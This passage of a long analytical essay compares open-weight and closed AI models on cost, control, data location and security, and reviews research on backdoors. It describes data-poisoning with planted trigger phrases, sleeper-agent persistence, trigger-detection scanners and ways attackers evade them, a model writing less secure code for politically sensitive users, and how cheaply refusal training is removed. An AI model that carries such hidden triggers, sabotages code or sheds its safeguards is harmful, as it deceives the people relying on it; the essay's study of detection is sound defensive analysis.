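An order to Moonshot could not have had the same effect on Kimi K3, because other firms already host it. A government would have to order each host on its territory to drop the model, and customers might then find a host abroad. Open weights are therefore enough for continued access as long as customers can reach a host. A company that cannot accept the risk of losing every host needs its own copy and the machines to run it.

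Self-hosting does not protect a company from a ban on using the model. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and the Defense Department's partners could no longer use its products. A similar order against K3 would apply to a defence contractor whether it rented the model or ran it on its own hardware.

An open harness around a closed model is a cheaper but partial protection. It lets a company switch to another developer's model, especially if the company has kept a tested fallback. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching between Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, minimal. Switching would have been enough in June. It would help a foreign company less if its main model and fallback both came from American developers and the US government restricted both at once.

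Ordinary interruptions are more common than government orders. VentureBeat reported that in spring 2026, as demand exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity, users had frequent outages and limits on how much they could use Claude. A company that owns its machines doesn't have to compete with other customers for them. But its own server can also break down, and a firm with one server and nobody on duty at night could easily be offline for longer than Anthropic's customers were.

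A provider can also change a model without withdrawing it. Fable 5 launched with hidden limits that worsened its answers about how to build powerful AI models. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these limits visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Few manufacturers would have run into the limits, but a customer who did could not have known why the answers were poor. A company that uses an open-weight model can choose a version and keep it. A host might still serve a compressed copy to save money without telling the company, but the company can check by running the same questions on the published weights and comparing the answers.

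### Where the data goes

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It acknowledged that this had real drawbacks with customers. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told the Financial Times that retention rules had held back the model's adoption, although he attributed the rules to the Trump administration. In September Anthropic introduced new safeguards for business customers. It said these could protect customers as effectively as keeping no data, while still letting it police misuse (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Customers have to take this largely on trust, as they do most promises about what happens on someone else's servers.

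A company that uses a hosted open model has the same problem with a different firm, but it can choose the host. For example, a hospital in Finland that must keep patient records in the country can rent machines there and run an open model on them, even if the model's developer has never done business in Finland. With a closed model, the hospital can choose only from the locations the developer offers.

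A company can keep prompts from every outside firm only by hosting the model itself and running the rest of the agent in-house too. Suppose the pump manufacturer runs K3 on its own server to keep its purchasing agent's supplier quotes private, but the quotes arrive in a mailbox that Microsoft hosts and end up in an accounting package on another firm's cloud. The manufacturer has then spent a great deal to keep the quotes from one outside company while two others still hold them. The same spending could make sense for its unpublished pump designs, which may never leave the engineering department's own network.

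### The value of customisation

A company can fine-tune an open model without owning the machines. It can rent computing power for a few days, train the model on its own examples, keep the resulting file and pay a host to run it, if the host accepts altered models. It needs its own machines only when the training examples are too sensitive for rented ones. Some closed providers have sold fine-tuning as a service, but the customer cannot take the tuned model elsewhere. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, so the company has to test those as well as accuracy.

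The clearest gains are in work that no provider sells, where users would otherwise have nothing. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little or no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. In East Africa, farmers photograph cassava leaves, and a model small enough to run on the phone diagnoses them without a signal.

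Most companies want help with work that general models already do fairly well, so the gain from fine-tuning depends on how many mistakes remain and what they cost. Suppose the pump maker's agent handles 2,000 requests a month and gets 4% of them wrong, and a buyer spends $10 worth of time correcting each mistake. Fine-tuning that halved the errors would prevent 40 mistakes and save $400 a month. Paying an engineer for a week to prepare the examples and check the result would use up several months of that saving. An insurer that reads 500,000 documents a month, with the same error rate and correction cost, would save $100,000 a month by halving its errors.

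Companies can get some of this gain without fine-tuning. Nvidia cites the $100 that CodeRabbit paid to fine-tune a Nemotron model, but that figure doesn't measure the benefit. To measure it, a company could run several hundred past cases that it has not used for training through the plain model, the same model with good instructions and worked examples, and the fine-tuned model. If instructions and examples work nearly as well as fine-tuning, the company can put its knowledge in the harness and stay free to use any model. It should repeat the test with each new base model, since a newer model may beat last year's fine-tuned one without any tuning.

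In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 18% named fine-tuning or customising as a difficulty with open models. The same share had trouble evaluating or comparing models, which a company needs to do to find out whether customisation has worked.

### Prices and the break-even point

Providers charge for tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads (input) and writes (output). In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $50 with Fable 5, $15 with Kimi K3 and 87 cents with DeepSeek V4, according to *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Fable's price has since fallen, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the current version at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

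A company that rents a model pays a price p per million output tokens. One that hosts its own pays a fixed monthly sum F for machines and staff, plus m per million tokens for electricity and other expenses that rise with use. At x million tokens a month, renting costs px and self-hosting costs F + mx. The two costs are equal when x = F/(p − m).

If F is $250,000, enough for several large servers and the engineers who maintain them, and m is $5, self-hosting breaks even with Fable 5 ($50) at 250,000/45, or about 5.6 billion tokens a month. It breaks even with hosted K3 ($15) at 250,000/10, or 25 billion. The table gives the monthly bill at several volumes, starting with the pump maker's 2,000 requests at an assumed 20,000 output tokens each.

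| Output tokens a month | Fable 5 at $50 | Hosted K3 at $15 | Self-hosted K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million (the pump maker) | $2,000 | $600 | $250,200 |
| 5.6 billion | $280,000 | $84,000 | $278,000 |
| 10 billion | $500,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| 25 billion | $1,250,000 | $375,000 | $375,000 |
| 50 billion | $2,500,000 | $750,000 | $500,000 |

A company that uses 10 billion tokens a month would save $200,000 a month by moving from Fable 5 to self-hosted K3, and might credit self-hosting for the saving. Renting hosted K3 would save it $350,000. Hosted K3 saves $35 per million tokens compared with Fable 5, while self-hosting saves at most $45 before fixed costs. The hosted model therefore gives at least 78% of the saving from self-hosting at any volume. With Fable 5.2 at $40 per million tokens, that minimum falls to 71%, and the break-even point for self-hosting against the closed model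 rises to 7.1 billion tokens a month.

The assumed fixed cost may also be too low for the larger volumes. Twenty-five billion tokens a month averages about 9,600 tokens a second. If the company's staff use the agent only during 200 working hours a month, the machines must produce nearly 35,000 a second in those hours and sit idle the rest of the time, which would raise F. A host can fill the idle hours with other customers' work. There is no break-even point against DeepSeek V4 at 87 cents, because the rental price is below the assumed running cost. A company could run its own smaller model for much less than $5, but hosts can also rent out smaller models cheaply.

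Closed models can also be cheap. According to Oz's *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, Anthropic's closed Sonnet 5 costs $15 per million output tokens, the same as K3 did in July. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 comes close to Fable 5 at half the price, and businesses were soon spending more on Opus 5. In July, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

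Between March and early autumn, the average price that Ramp's customers paid for a million tokens of all kinds fell by 41%, from $1.15 to $0.68. Ramp attributes this to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, and describes companies that now give staff a cheaper model by default. It doesn't think adoption of open models drove the trend. Competition from open models may still have contributed to the price cuts, in which case even companies that have never used an open model are benefiting from that competition.

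### The cost of a finished task

The price of output tokens is a poor guide to the cost of a finished job, because agents read far more than they write. The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each with 20,000 tokens of context, and produces 5,000 tokens of output. With Fable 5.2, the output costs 20 cents. The input costs $1.60 at the full price, but only about 20 cents if the provider stores the context after the first step, which is called caching, and charges its reduced rate of $0.20 per million tokens for reading it again. Careful caching therefore saves about $1.40 in this example, while switching to a model with free output would save 20 cents.

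Models also differ in how many tokens they need and how often they succeed. Suppose a closed model priced at $50 per million output tokens uses 20,000 tokens on an order and gets 90% of orders right, while an open model priced at $15 uses 40,000 and gets 80% right. The tokens cost $1.00 per order for the closed model and $0.60 for the open one. If the buyer spends $10 worth of time on each failure, the average cost per order rises to $2.00 for the closed model and $2.60 for the open one. If failures cost almost nothing, the open model remains cheaper.

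On difficult work, a model's success rate can matter more than its price. Fable 5.2 solved more than five times as many of Amazon's very long tasks as the open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. If K3.1 Pro costs the same as K3 did in July and both models use the same number of tokens, each solved task costs about twice as much with K3.1 Pro as with Fable 5.2. Under the same assumptions, K3.1 Pro would cost well under half as much as Fable 5.2 on the public coding test where the two models scored nearly the same.

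If K3 uses twice as many tokens as Fable 5 for the same work, the running cost doubles to $10 for every million Fable tokens replaced, but the break-even point rises only from 5.6 to 6.25 billion Fable tokens. To reach it, the company's machines would have to produce 12.5 billion K3 tokens. The comparison between self-hosted and hosted K3 stays the same, because both use the same model.

Evidence from companies suggests that plans go wrong because of the fixed costs. In Mozilla's survey, the most common difficulty with open models was the cost of infrastructure or computing, which 27% of developers named. Security, privacy or compliance concerns followed at 26%, maintenance and updates at 24% and the complexity of deployment at 23%, while only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers who had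 given up on open models were no more likely to name cost than those who still used them, but they were more likely to name operational problems. These results are more believable because Mozilla campaigns for open AI and had reason to hope for better ones.

Companies that use open models don't necessarily spend less, either. In June the median business on Ramp's model-serving platforms spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median AI-buying business and 21% more than in May. These businesses were already heavy users, so the figures don't show what they would have spent without cheaper models. Ramp's economist thinks they are doing more with AI because prices are lower.

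### New dependencies

A company that leaves a closed provider still depends on other firms. K3 runs on advanced chips, and the Commerce Department, which forced the withdrawal of Fable 5, also controls which of them American firms may sell abroad. The United States and China together hold about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Nolan cites, and the European Union gets more than 70% of its cloud computing from firms outside the bloc. A European company that moves from Claude to a hosted K3 may still be using an American cloud firm's servers.

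A ban on chip sales disrupts a company more slowly than the loss of a rented model. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in one evening. Chips a company already has keep working after a ban, so it has time to find another supplier before it needs more chips or has to replace old ones.

Self-hosting also makes a company dependent on a few of its own employees. If two engineers run the pump maker's server and both leave, the company may have no one who can update the model or restore it after a fault. Larger companies seem to have this problem too. Mozilla found that they get closed models into production more often than small ones, but that size makes little difference with open models. Mozilla attributes this to a lack of tools rather than small budgets.

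A company that uses an open-weight model still depends on the developer to train the next version. It can usually keep using its copy under the original licence, and the Apache 2.0 licence states that its copyright permission is irrevocable, provided users keep to its terms. But the developer can release the next version under stricter terms or as a closed service. HashiCorp tightened its terms for ordinary software in 2023, when it moved Terraform, a widely used program for managing servers, from an open-source licence to one that restricts competitors. Other firms have since developed the last open version as OpenTofu. Companies could also keep using and fine-tuning the last open version of K3, but to train a good successor they would need data that Moonshot has not published and computing power that few of them could afford.

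Without a successor, a company's current model falls behind newer ones. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. At that rate, a model frozen for a year can handle tasks only about one-eighth as long as the newest open models can. This may not matter for the purchasing agent, because reading five quotes will take no longer next year, and a model that never changes is easier to test. A software company whose rivals adopt each new release would notice the disadvantage within months.

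Warner advises European companies to treat independence as a matter of degree and to secure control over the most important parts of their systems. Many will choose less independence than politicians would like. In a survey by CUDO Compute, a cloud firm that would gain from demand for local computing, 43% of organisations said that cost and performance still outweighed sovereignty when they decided where to run AI.

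## Checking an open model for hidden faults

A company that runs its own model takes over the job of finding the model's faults, which a closed provider would otherwise do. Huang argued in July that open models are more secure because anyone can look for their weaknesses and repair them. The evidence supports him on faults whose subject a tester can guess, but much less on faults someone has deliberately hidden.

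### What testers can do with the weights

With a model's weights, testers can repeat their own or another team's experiment on exactly the same model years later. A closed service that changes its model does not allow this. The weights also let testers run the model without the provider's filters. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the security firm CrowdStrike, tested the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 instead of DeepSeek's app or hosted service, so any odd behaviour had to come from the model and not from a filter in front of it.

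Researchers can also study the model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, examines models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger sequence. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features, and found features that pick out the triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of these did not control the switch, so an engineer who found them would not know how to turn it off. Suppressing certain other features did prevent the switch. But the researchers already knew the trigger, which a company checking a downloaded model would not.

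This work doesn't need the developer's permission. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 deliberately poisoned models for *ToxScreen* from open ones such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and released them so that others could practise finding the faults. They could not have published altered copies of a closed model.

A model's weights do not show what data it was trained on or why it behaves as it does. CrowdStrike could read R1's reasoning word for word but could not establish the cause of what it found. Most users have even less information. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that a typical person who downloads a fine-tuned model can neither inspect its training data nor compare it with the original weights. If someone discovered that a strange phrase made a fully open model such as K2-Horizon misbehave, they could search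 the published training data for that phrase and perhaps find the documents responsible.

### Three meanings of "backdoor"

Chinese models' share of the world's AI work rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later, according to *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026). American officials have named backdoors as one reason to restrict these models. Huang said in July that "there is a misconception that somehow there are backdoors" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). "Backdoor" can mean at least three different faults, and his claim is more accurate for some than for others.

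The simplest hidden fault is a channel that sends a customer's data to the developer. A file of weights cannot open a network connection on its own. The pump manufacturer could run K3 on a server whose runtime blocks every connection except those to the company's mail and ordering systems. The agent could still send data out by email, so the runtime should also restrict it to the addresses of approved suppliers. Huang is right about downloaded models when they are isolated in this way.

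Some critics are concerned about Moonshot's cloud service. Bill Conner, chief executive of the software firm Jitterbit, warned in ITPro's *‘These Chinese models are excellent’* that the service stores data in China. A company may well avoid the service for that reason, but the warning does not apply to a copy of K3 running in the company's own building.

"Backdoor" can also mean malicious code in the downloaded files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide a program in a model file so that loading the file runs it. This is ordinary malware with ordinary remedies. The older pickle format can carry instructions along with the weights, while the newer safetensors format holds only numbers and their labels. Malware scanners can check the rest of the download. Some new models include Python code, which an engineer should read before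 running it.

Openness helps protect against malicious code, much as it does with Linux. The country of origin matters little. A file that a stranger uploads under a familiar name is probably more dangerous than one from Moonshot's own page. Huang did not address this risk, but a careful company can manage it.

The third fault is a hidden trigger in the weights. Suppose a model had learned to favour any quote containing the phrase "spring tide valve". Isolation would not stop the resulting order, because the pump maker's agent would place it through the usual system with an approved supplier. A malware scan would find nothing, because the weights would still be numbers in a safe format. The company's only protection would be the $5,000 limit, which the harness enforces regardless of the model's output.

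Nobody seems to have found a trigger of this kind in a major Chinese model. Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World reported in August that no security backdoor had been publicly documented in one, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). A researcher writing for Origin looked for public evidence that any state gives its laboratories a ready-made backdoor and found none. This gives Huang some support, but "unproven" would have been more accurate than "misconception", because current methods cannot establish that the triggers are absent.

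### How few documents it takes to plant a trigger

An outsider could also plant a trigger, because models learn from text on the public web and outsiders can write some of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it met the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

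At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable each token of the text is. They treat a rise of 50 as a visible breakdown, and the trigger caused rises of more than 200. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data. At 0.1%, one of the shares they studied, the attacker would have needed 260 million tokens for the same model, about 600 times as many.

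Someone who can publish a few hundred web pages could therefore try this against any developer, American or Chinese, without the developer knowing. The experiment doesn't show that it would work against K3, which has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model tested. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and developers filter their data.

Huang responded to the worry about backdoors by saying that users can fine-tune the model. But when Souly and colleagues trained another model to switch from English to German on a trigger, further training on clean data weakened the effect only slowly. According to Microsoft, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper showed in 2024 that a planted trigger could still work after several kinds of safety training. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) also cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues on models whose hidden behaviour appears only after fine-tuning.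 A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model should therefore test the result as if it were a new model.

### Political topics and insecure code

CrowdStrike found a conditional fault in a widely used model, though probably nobody planted it. Its researchers tried 50 coding tasks in 121 settings, each made by adding an irrelevant phrase to the model's instructions, such as one saying that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model, and used another AI model to grade the security of the code. In a check against a human's grades for 85 of the answers, the AI grader was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

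R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added phrase and 27.2% of the time with the phrase about the Tibetan control system. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. R1 gave 250 answers in each setting, so the difference is about 20 answers. If the answers were independent and the model had no bias, chance would produce a gap that large in about 3% of single comparisons, and so in a few of the 121 settings.

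The pattern across settings is better evidence, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code. The refusals are even clearer evidence, because R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never refused. Sometimes R1 wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused.

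CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad behaviour in general. This is a guess, and the weights alone cannot confirm it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls accidental faults of this sort "natural" trojans. A model picks them up from misleading patterns in its data, and an attacker can exploit them like planted ones. A bank that installs the insecure code suffers the same damage whether the fault was accidental or planted.

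The consulting firm Booz Allen, a large contractor to the American government, ran a similar test in 2026 on four Chinese models and one American one. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, one of them 130% more, according to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026). The American model did not. The fourth Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, performed best overall in the results that Booz Allen (2026) published in May. A model's Chinese origin is therefore not enough to show that it has this fault. All four Chinese models refused some coding tasks on subjects sensitive to Beijing. The rates ranged from 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80% for MiniMax M2.5, with Kimi K2.5 at 32%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused 2% of the same tasks, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding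 models in U.S. software*.

Outsiders can sometimes repair a fault once they know about it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that one of DeepSeek's open models claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A model distilled from it answered that the evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in such facilities. In both this case and CrowdStrike's, the testers knew which subjects to try. Testers would find it harder to guess the phrase an attacker might choose than to list China's political sensitivities.

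### The limits of random testing

Suppose the pump maker runs n tests drawn at random from its ordinary purchasing work, and the model passes them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.03%. At 2,000 requests a month, the company can expect at most about 0.6 ordinary mistakes a month, or one every seven weeks.

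Suppose the model has a trigger that appears in one input per hundred million. The chance that n random tests include it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ. For 10,000 tests, this is 0.01%.

| Clean random tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of meeting a trigger found in one input per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 1% |
| 100 million | 0.000003% | 63% |
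| 300 million | 0.000001% | 95% |

Running 300 million tests would cost $2.25 million for output alone, assuming 500 output tokens per test and K3's July price of $15 per million output tokens. The company would still have to check the answers.

The bound also holds only if future inputs resemble the tests. An attacker can deliberately put the trigger phrase in an email to the purchasing agent, so the failure rate could be one in a hundred million during the tests and 100% on the day of the attack. A filter might recognise the instructions in a prompt injection email, but a hidden trigger such as "spring tide valve" looks like the name of a part.

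Testers are more likely to find a hidden behaviour if inexact versions of its trigger also set it off. Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often did so, and in some models a single token was enough. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, in up to 97% of cases. But an attacker can train a model to respond more selectively. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger.

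### Searching for an unknown trigger

Since random tests are so unlikely to include a rare trigger, researchers have tried to recover the trigger from the model itself. The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 relies on the finding that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. When prompted with only the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a chat, such a model may repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then checks which fragments the model's attention concentrates on and which make its output unusually predictable.

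Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models without a false alarm (Khilar, 2026, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*). It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies between answers, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

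The memorisation may not always be there to exploit. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for it in a model they had poisoned themselves and found only weak signs. Their own method takes a second model, which they assume to be clean, and trains it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then compare the two models on a wider set of prompts. The two match on ordinary requests, such as how to bake a cake, but differ near the trigger, because the copy was never trained on the suspect's hidden behaviour.

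The triggered prompts stood out by more than 200 standard deviations in a model that quoted Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. They stood out by about 7 in a model that became politically slanted only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The researchers built both models as test cases, but the method also ranked relevant political topics well above chance in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which was not built as one. However, the method depends on having test prompts close to the trigger, and the researchers added a few groups of such prompts by hand.

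In a more direct search, Hughes and colleagues attached each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they released the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, so the test shows only that the method can pick out a trigger that is already among the candidates. The same list would yield 576 million two-token phrases to test. Three methods that construct a trigger step by step never recovered the planted one, and found general ways around the model's safeguards instead. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers depend on a model's awareness of its situation rather than on simple words.

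Khilar's paper, from November 2026, reports the most striking success. His method finds a trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. It compares the model with the base it was fine-tuned from and with a few clean fine-tunes, then ranks every token by how unusually the suspect model's weights respond to it. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, all on models with under half a billion parameters. When Khilar trained models to evade the method, as an attacker who knew about it could, the top token belonged to the trigger in neither of two cases, and the trigger still worked every time. The method suits a company that receives a fine-tuned Llama from a stranger. It doesn't help with K3, because Moonshot also trained the base, so there is no trusted version to compare it with.

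None of these experiments used a model close to K3's size. TrojAI, a research programme that the American intelligence agencies began planning in 2019, found that methods that examine only the weights perform significantly worse on large models. Reese and colleagues report that completely removing a known trojan is also an unsolved problem. Khilar reviews proofs that someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test, at least in certain kinds of network. The proofs do not cover an attacker who can only poison the training data, so a company may be more likely to catch a trigger planted by an outsider than one planted by a dishonest developer.

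Monitoring the model while it works may be more practical than searching for triggers beforehand. In models built for testing, simple classifiers that read internal activity detected when the models misbehaved, without knowing the trigger, and scored above 99% on a standard measure of accuracy. A company that hosts its own model can install such a monitor, while a customer of a closed service depends on the provider to run one. A trigger trained to evade a known monitor might still get past it.

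### Closed models and the missing comparison

Supporters of open models reply that closed models can have all these faults and customers cannot check for them. They are right on the main point. Any developer that trains on the public web can take in poisoned pages, and Souly and colleagues repeated some of their fine-tuning attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Microsoft's scanner cannot check a model that is available only as a service. Anthropic, a closed provider, also deliberately shipped Fable 5 with hidden conditional limits.

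Outsiders can still find a good deal with prompts alone. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that when researchers questioned GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese and English, the Chinese answers were friendlier to Beijing. Uren (2025) discussed CrowdStrike's results alongside the slant of Elon Musk's Grok. Developers of closed models also have the training data, which users of K3 lack. The developers can search it for a suspicious phrase, but their customers have to trust that they do.

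The public record does not show that outsiders find faults sooner when they have the weights. CrowdStrike published its results ten months after DeepSeek released R1, and it found the insecure code by sending prompts, which would have worked on a closed service too. Having the weights did let CrowdStrike rule out a filter as the cause and test the model without asking permission.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would plant the same faults in several models, including some designed to evade detection, and randomly assign teams to one of three kinds of access: a hosted service only, the weights, or the weights and training data together. The teams would have equal time and money, and would report what they found, how long it took and how many false alarms they raised. Much of the method already exists, since TrojAI's organisers scored detectors on models that the competing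 teams had not seen. If the teams with weights were clearly faster than those with only a service, the result would give Huang's premise the support it now lacks. If only the teams with training data were faster, the result would favour releases like K2-Horizon and provide little support for K3.

A public register of faults in released models would test the premise outside the laboratory. It would need to record when each model was released, when and how each fault was discovered, and when most users had a corrected version. Open models could do worse on correction times even if their faults were discovered sooner. Suppose outsiders find a fault in K3 within a month, but half the companies running their own copies take a year to replace those copies. A closed provider that took three months to find the same fault could correct it for every customer the next day.

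## Removable safeguards and weights that cannot be recalled

The pump manufacturer checks its copy of K3 because it wants the model to behave well. Some of the other people who download the same file will want it to behave badly, and the main safety argument against releasing very capable weights is about them. It has four premises:

1. Users can remove a released model's safeguards.
2. Nobody can monitor all the copies.
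3. Nobody can take the copies back.
4. Some capabilities could let a few people cause mass harm.

The fourth premise limits the argument to dangerous models. If a model can only translate letters and compare quotes, it hardly matters who removes its safeguards.

### Amodei's statement of 27 July

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, set out his version of the argument on the day Moonshot released K3's weights. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied this. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

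His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This fear has little to do with openness, because the most dangerous model of that kind might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

His second concern is misuse. Powerful models might help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, and might also have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may carry more risk here than closed ones, whichever country they come from, because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them, monitor their use or withdraw them. But he thinks banning business use would not reduce this risk, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to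 plan such attacks. He would rather require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

Amodei agrees with much of the open letter that NVIDIA and others signed, including its points about access, competition and customer control. He rejects two of its claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He considers the opposite "at least as likely". He argues that the signatories have assumed an answer that should come from testing, but he doesn't claim to know that attackers will gain more.

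### What happens to safeguards after release

A closed provider protects a model in several layers. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs separate programs called classifiers that screen prompts and answers, watches for suspicious patterns of use and bans customers who misuse the service. Only the refusal training is in the weights. The other layers run on the provider's servers, so a person who downloads a model doesn't receive them.

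Refusal training is also the easiest safeguard to undo. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which a few hundred steps of further training restored what developers had tried to suppress, at negligible cost. Recent testers have seldom needed further training. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave 70 short hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro. The model occasionally refused, but the testers got past its refusals with little effort. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws,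 or from attacking a simulated network. The first premise therefore holds, and K3 had few cybersecurity safeguards to remove.

The second premise is true but holds less fully in practice. Because of K3's size, most users reach it through a host, which can screen requests and close accounts. Someone who wants to avoid being observed has to run it on their own or rented machines. Two standard servers with eight H200 chips each would hold K3. At $5 per chip-hour, a price Maiwald and colleagues use in one of their estimates, they would cost $80 an hour. That would deter a casual attacker but not a gang that expects a million-dollar ransom. Smaller open models need far less hardware, and today's small models can do things that only large ones could do two years ago.

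Nobody seriously disputes the third premise, and the letter's signatories concede it. It matters because a developer's estimate of a model's danger on release day may be wrong. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that a model will help criminals do $1 billion of damage a year. If the model is closed, and the developer notices the damage after a month and blocks it, the expected loss is 1/50 × 1/12 × $1 billion, or about $1.7 million. If the same model's weights are public and the capability stays useful to criminals for three years, the expected loss is 1/50 × 3 × $1 billion, or $60 million.

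The same released weights can also become more dangerous over time as people build better harnesses, connect the model to new tools and find better ways to train it further. A safety test on release day therefore measures only what testers could get out of the model by then. On the other hand, the three years in the example might be too long for some capabilities. A model's knowledge of last year's software flaws becomes less useful as companies install fixes, but knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous would stay useful much longer.

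### Protections built in during training

If users can remove the safeguards added to a finished model, its developer might do better never to train it on the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 project by EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that trains open models, applied this idea to several language models of 6.9 billion parameters, training them from scratch on data from which text related to biological threats had been removed. The filtered models were no worse at unrelated tasks. They resisted deliberate retraining on biothreat text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with protections added after training.

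Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, calculated that an attack of ten thousand steps costs roughly $50. The original team ran four such attacks in about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which is under ten chip-hours each. The estimate leaves out a suitable collection of text and the skill to train a model, which many people would find harder to get than $50. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. An agent has search tools by design, so filtering protects an agent less than it protects a model that works alone.

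Maiwald and colleagues then measured durability themselves on protein language models. These models learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences, much as a language model predicts words, and biologists use them to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Their developers usually publish the weights, and some have left viral data out of training as a safeguard. The researchers trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and some without viral proteins.

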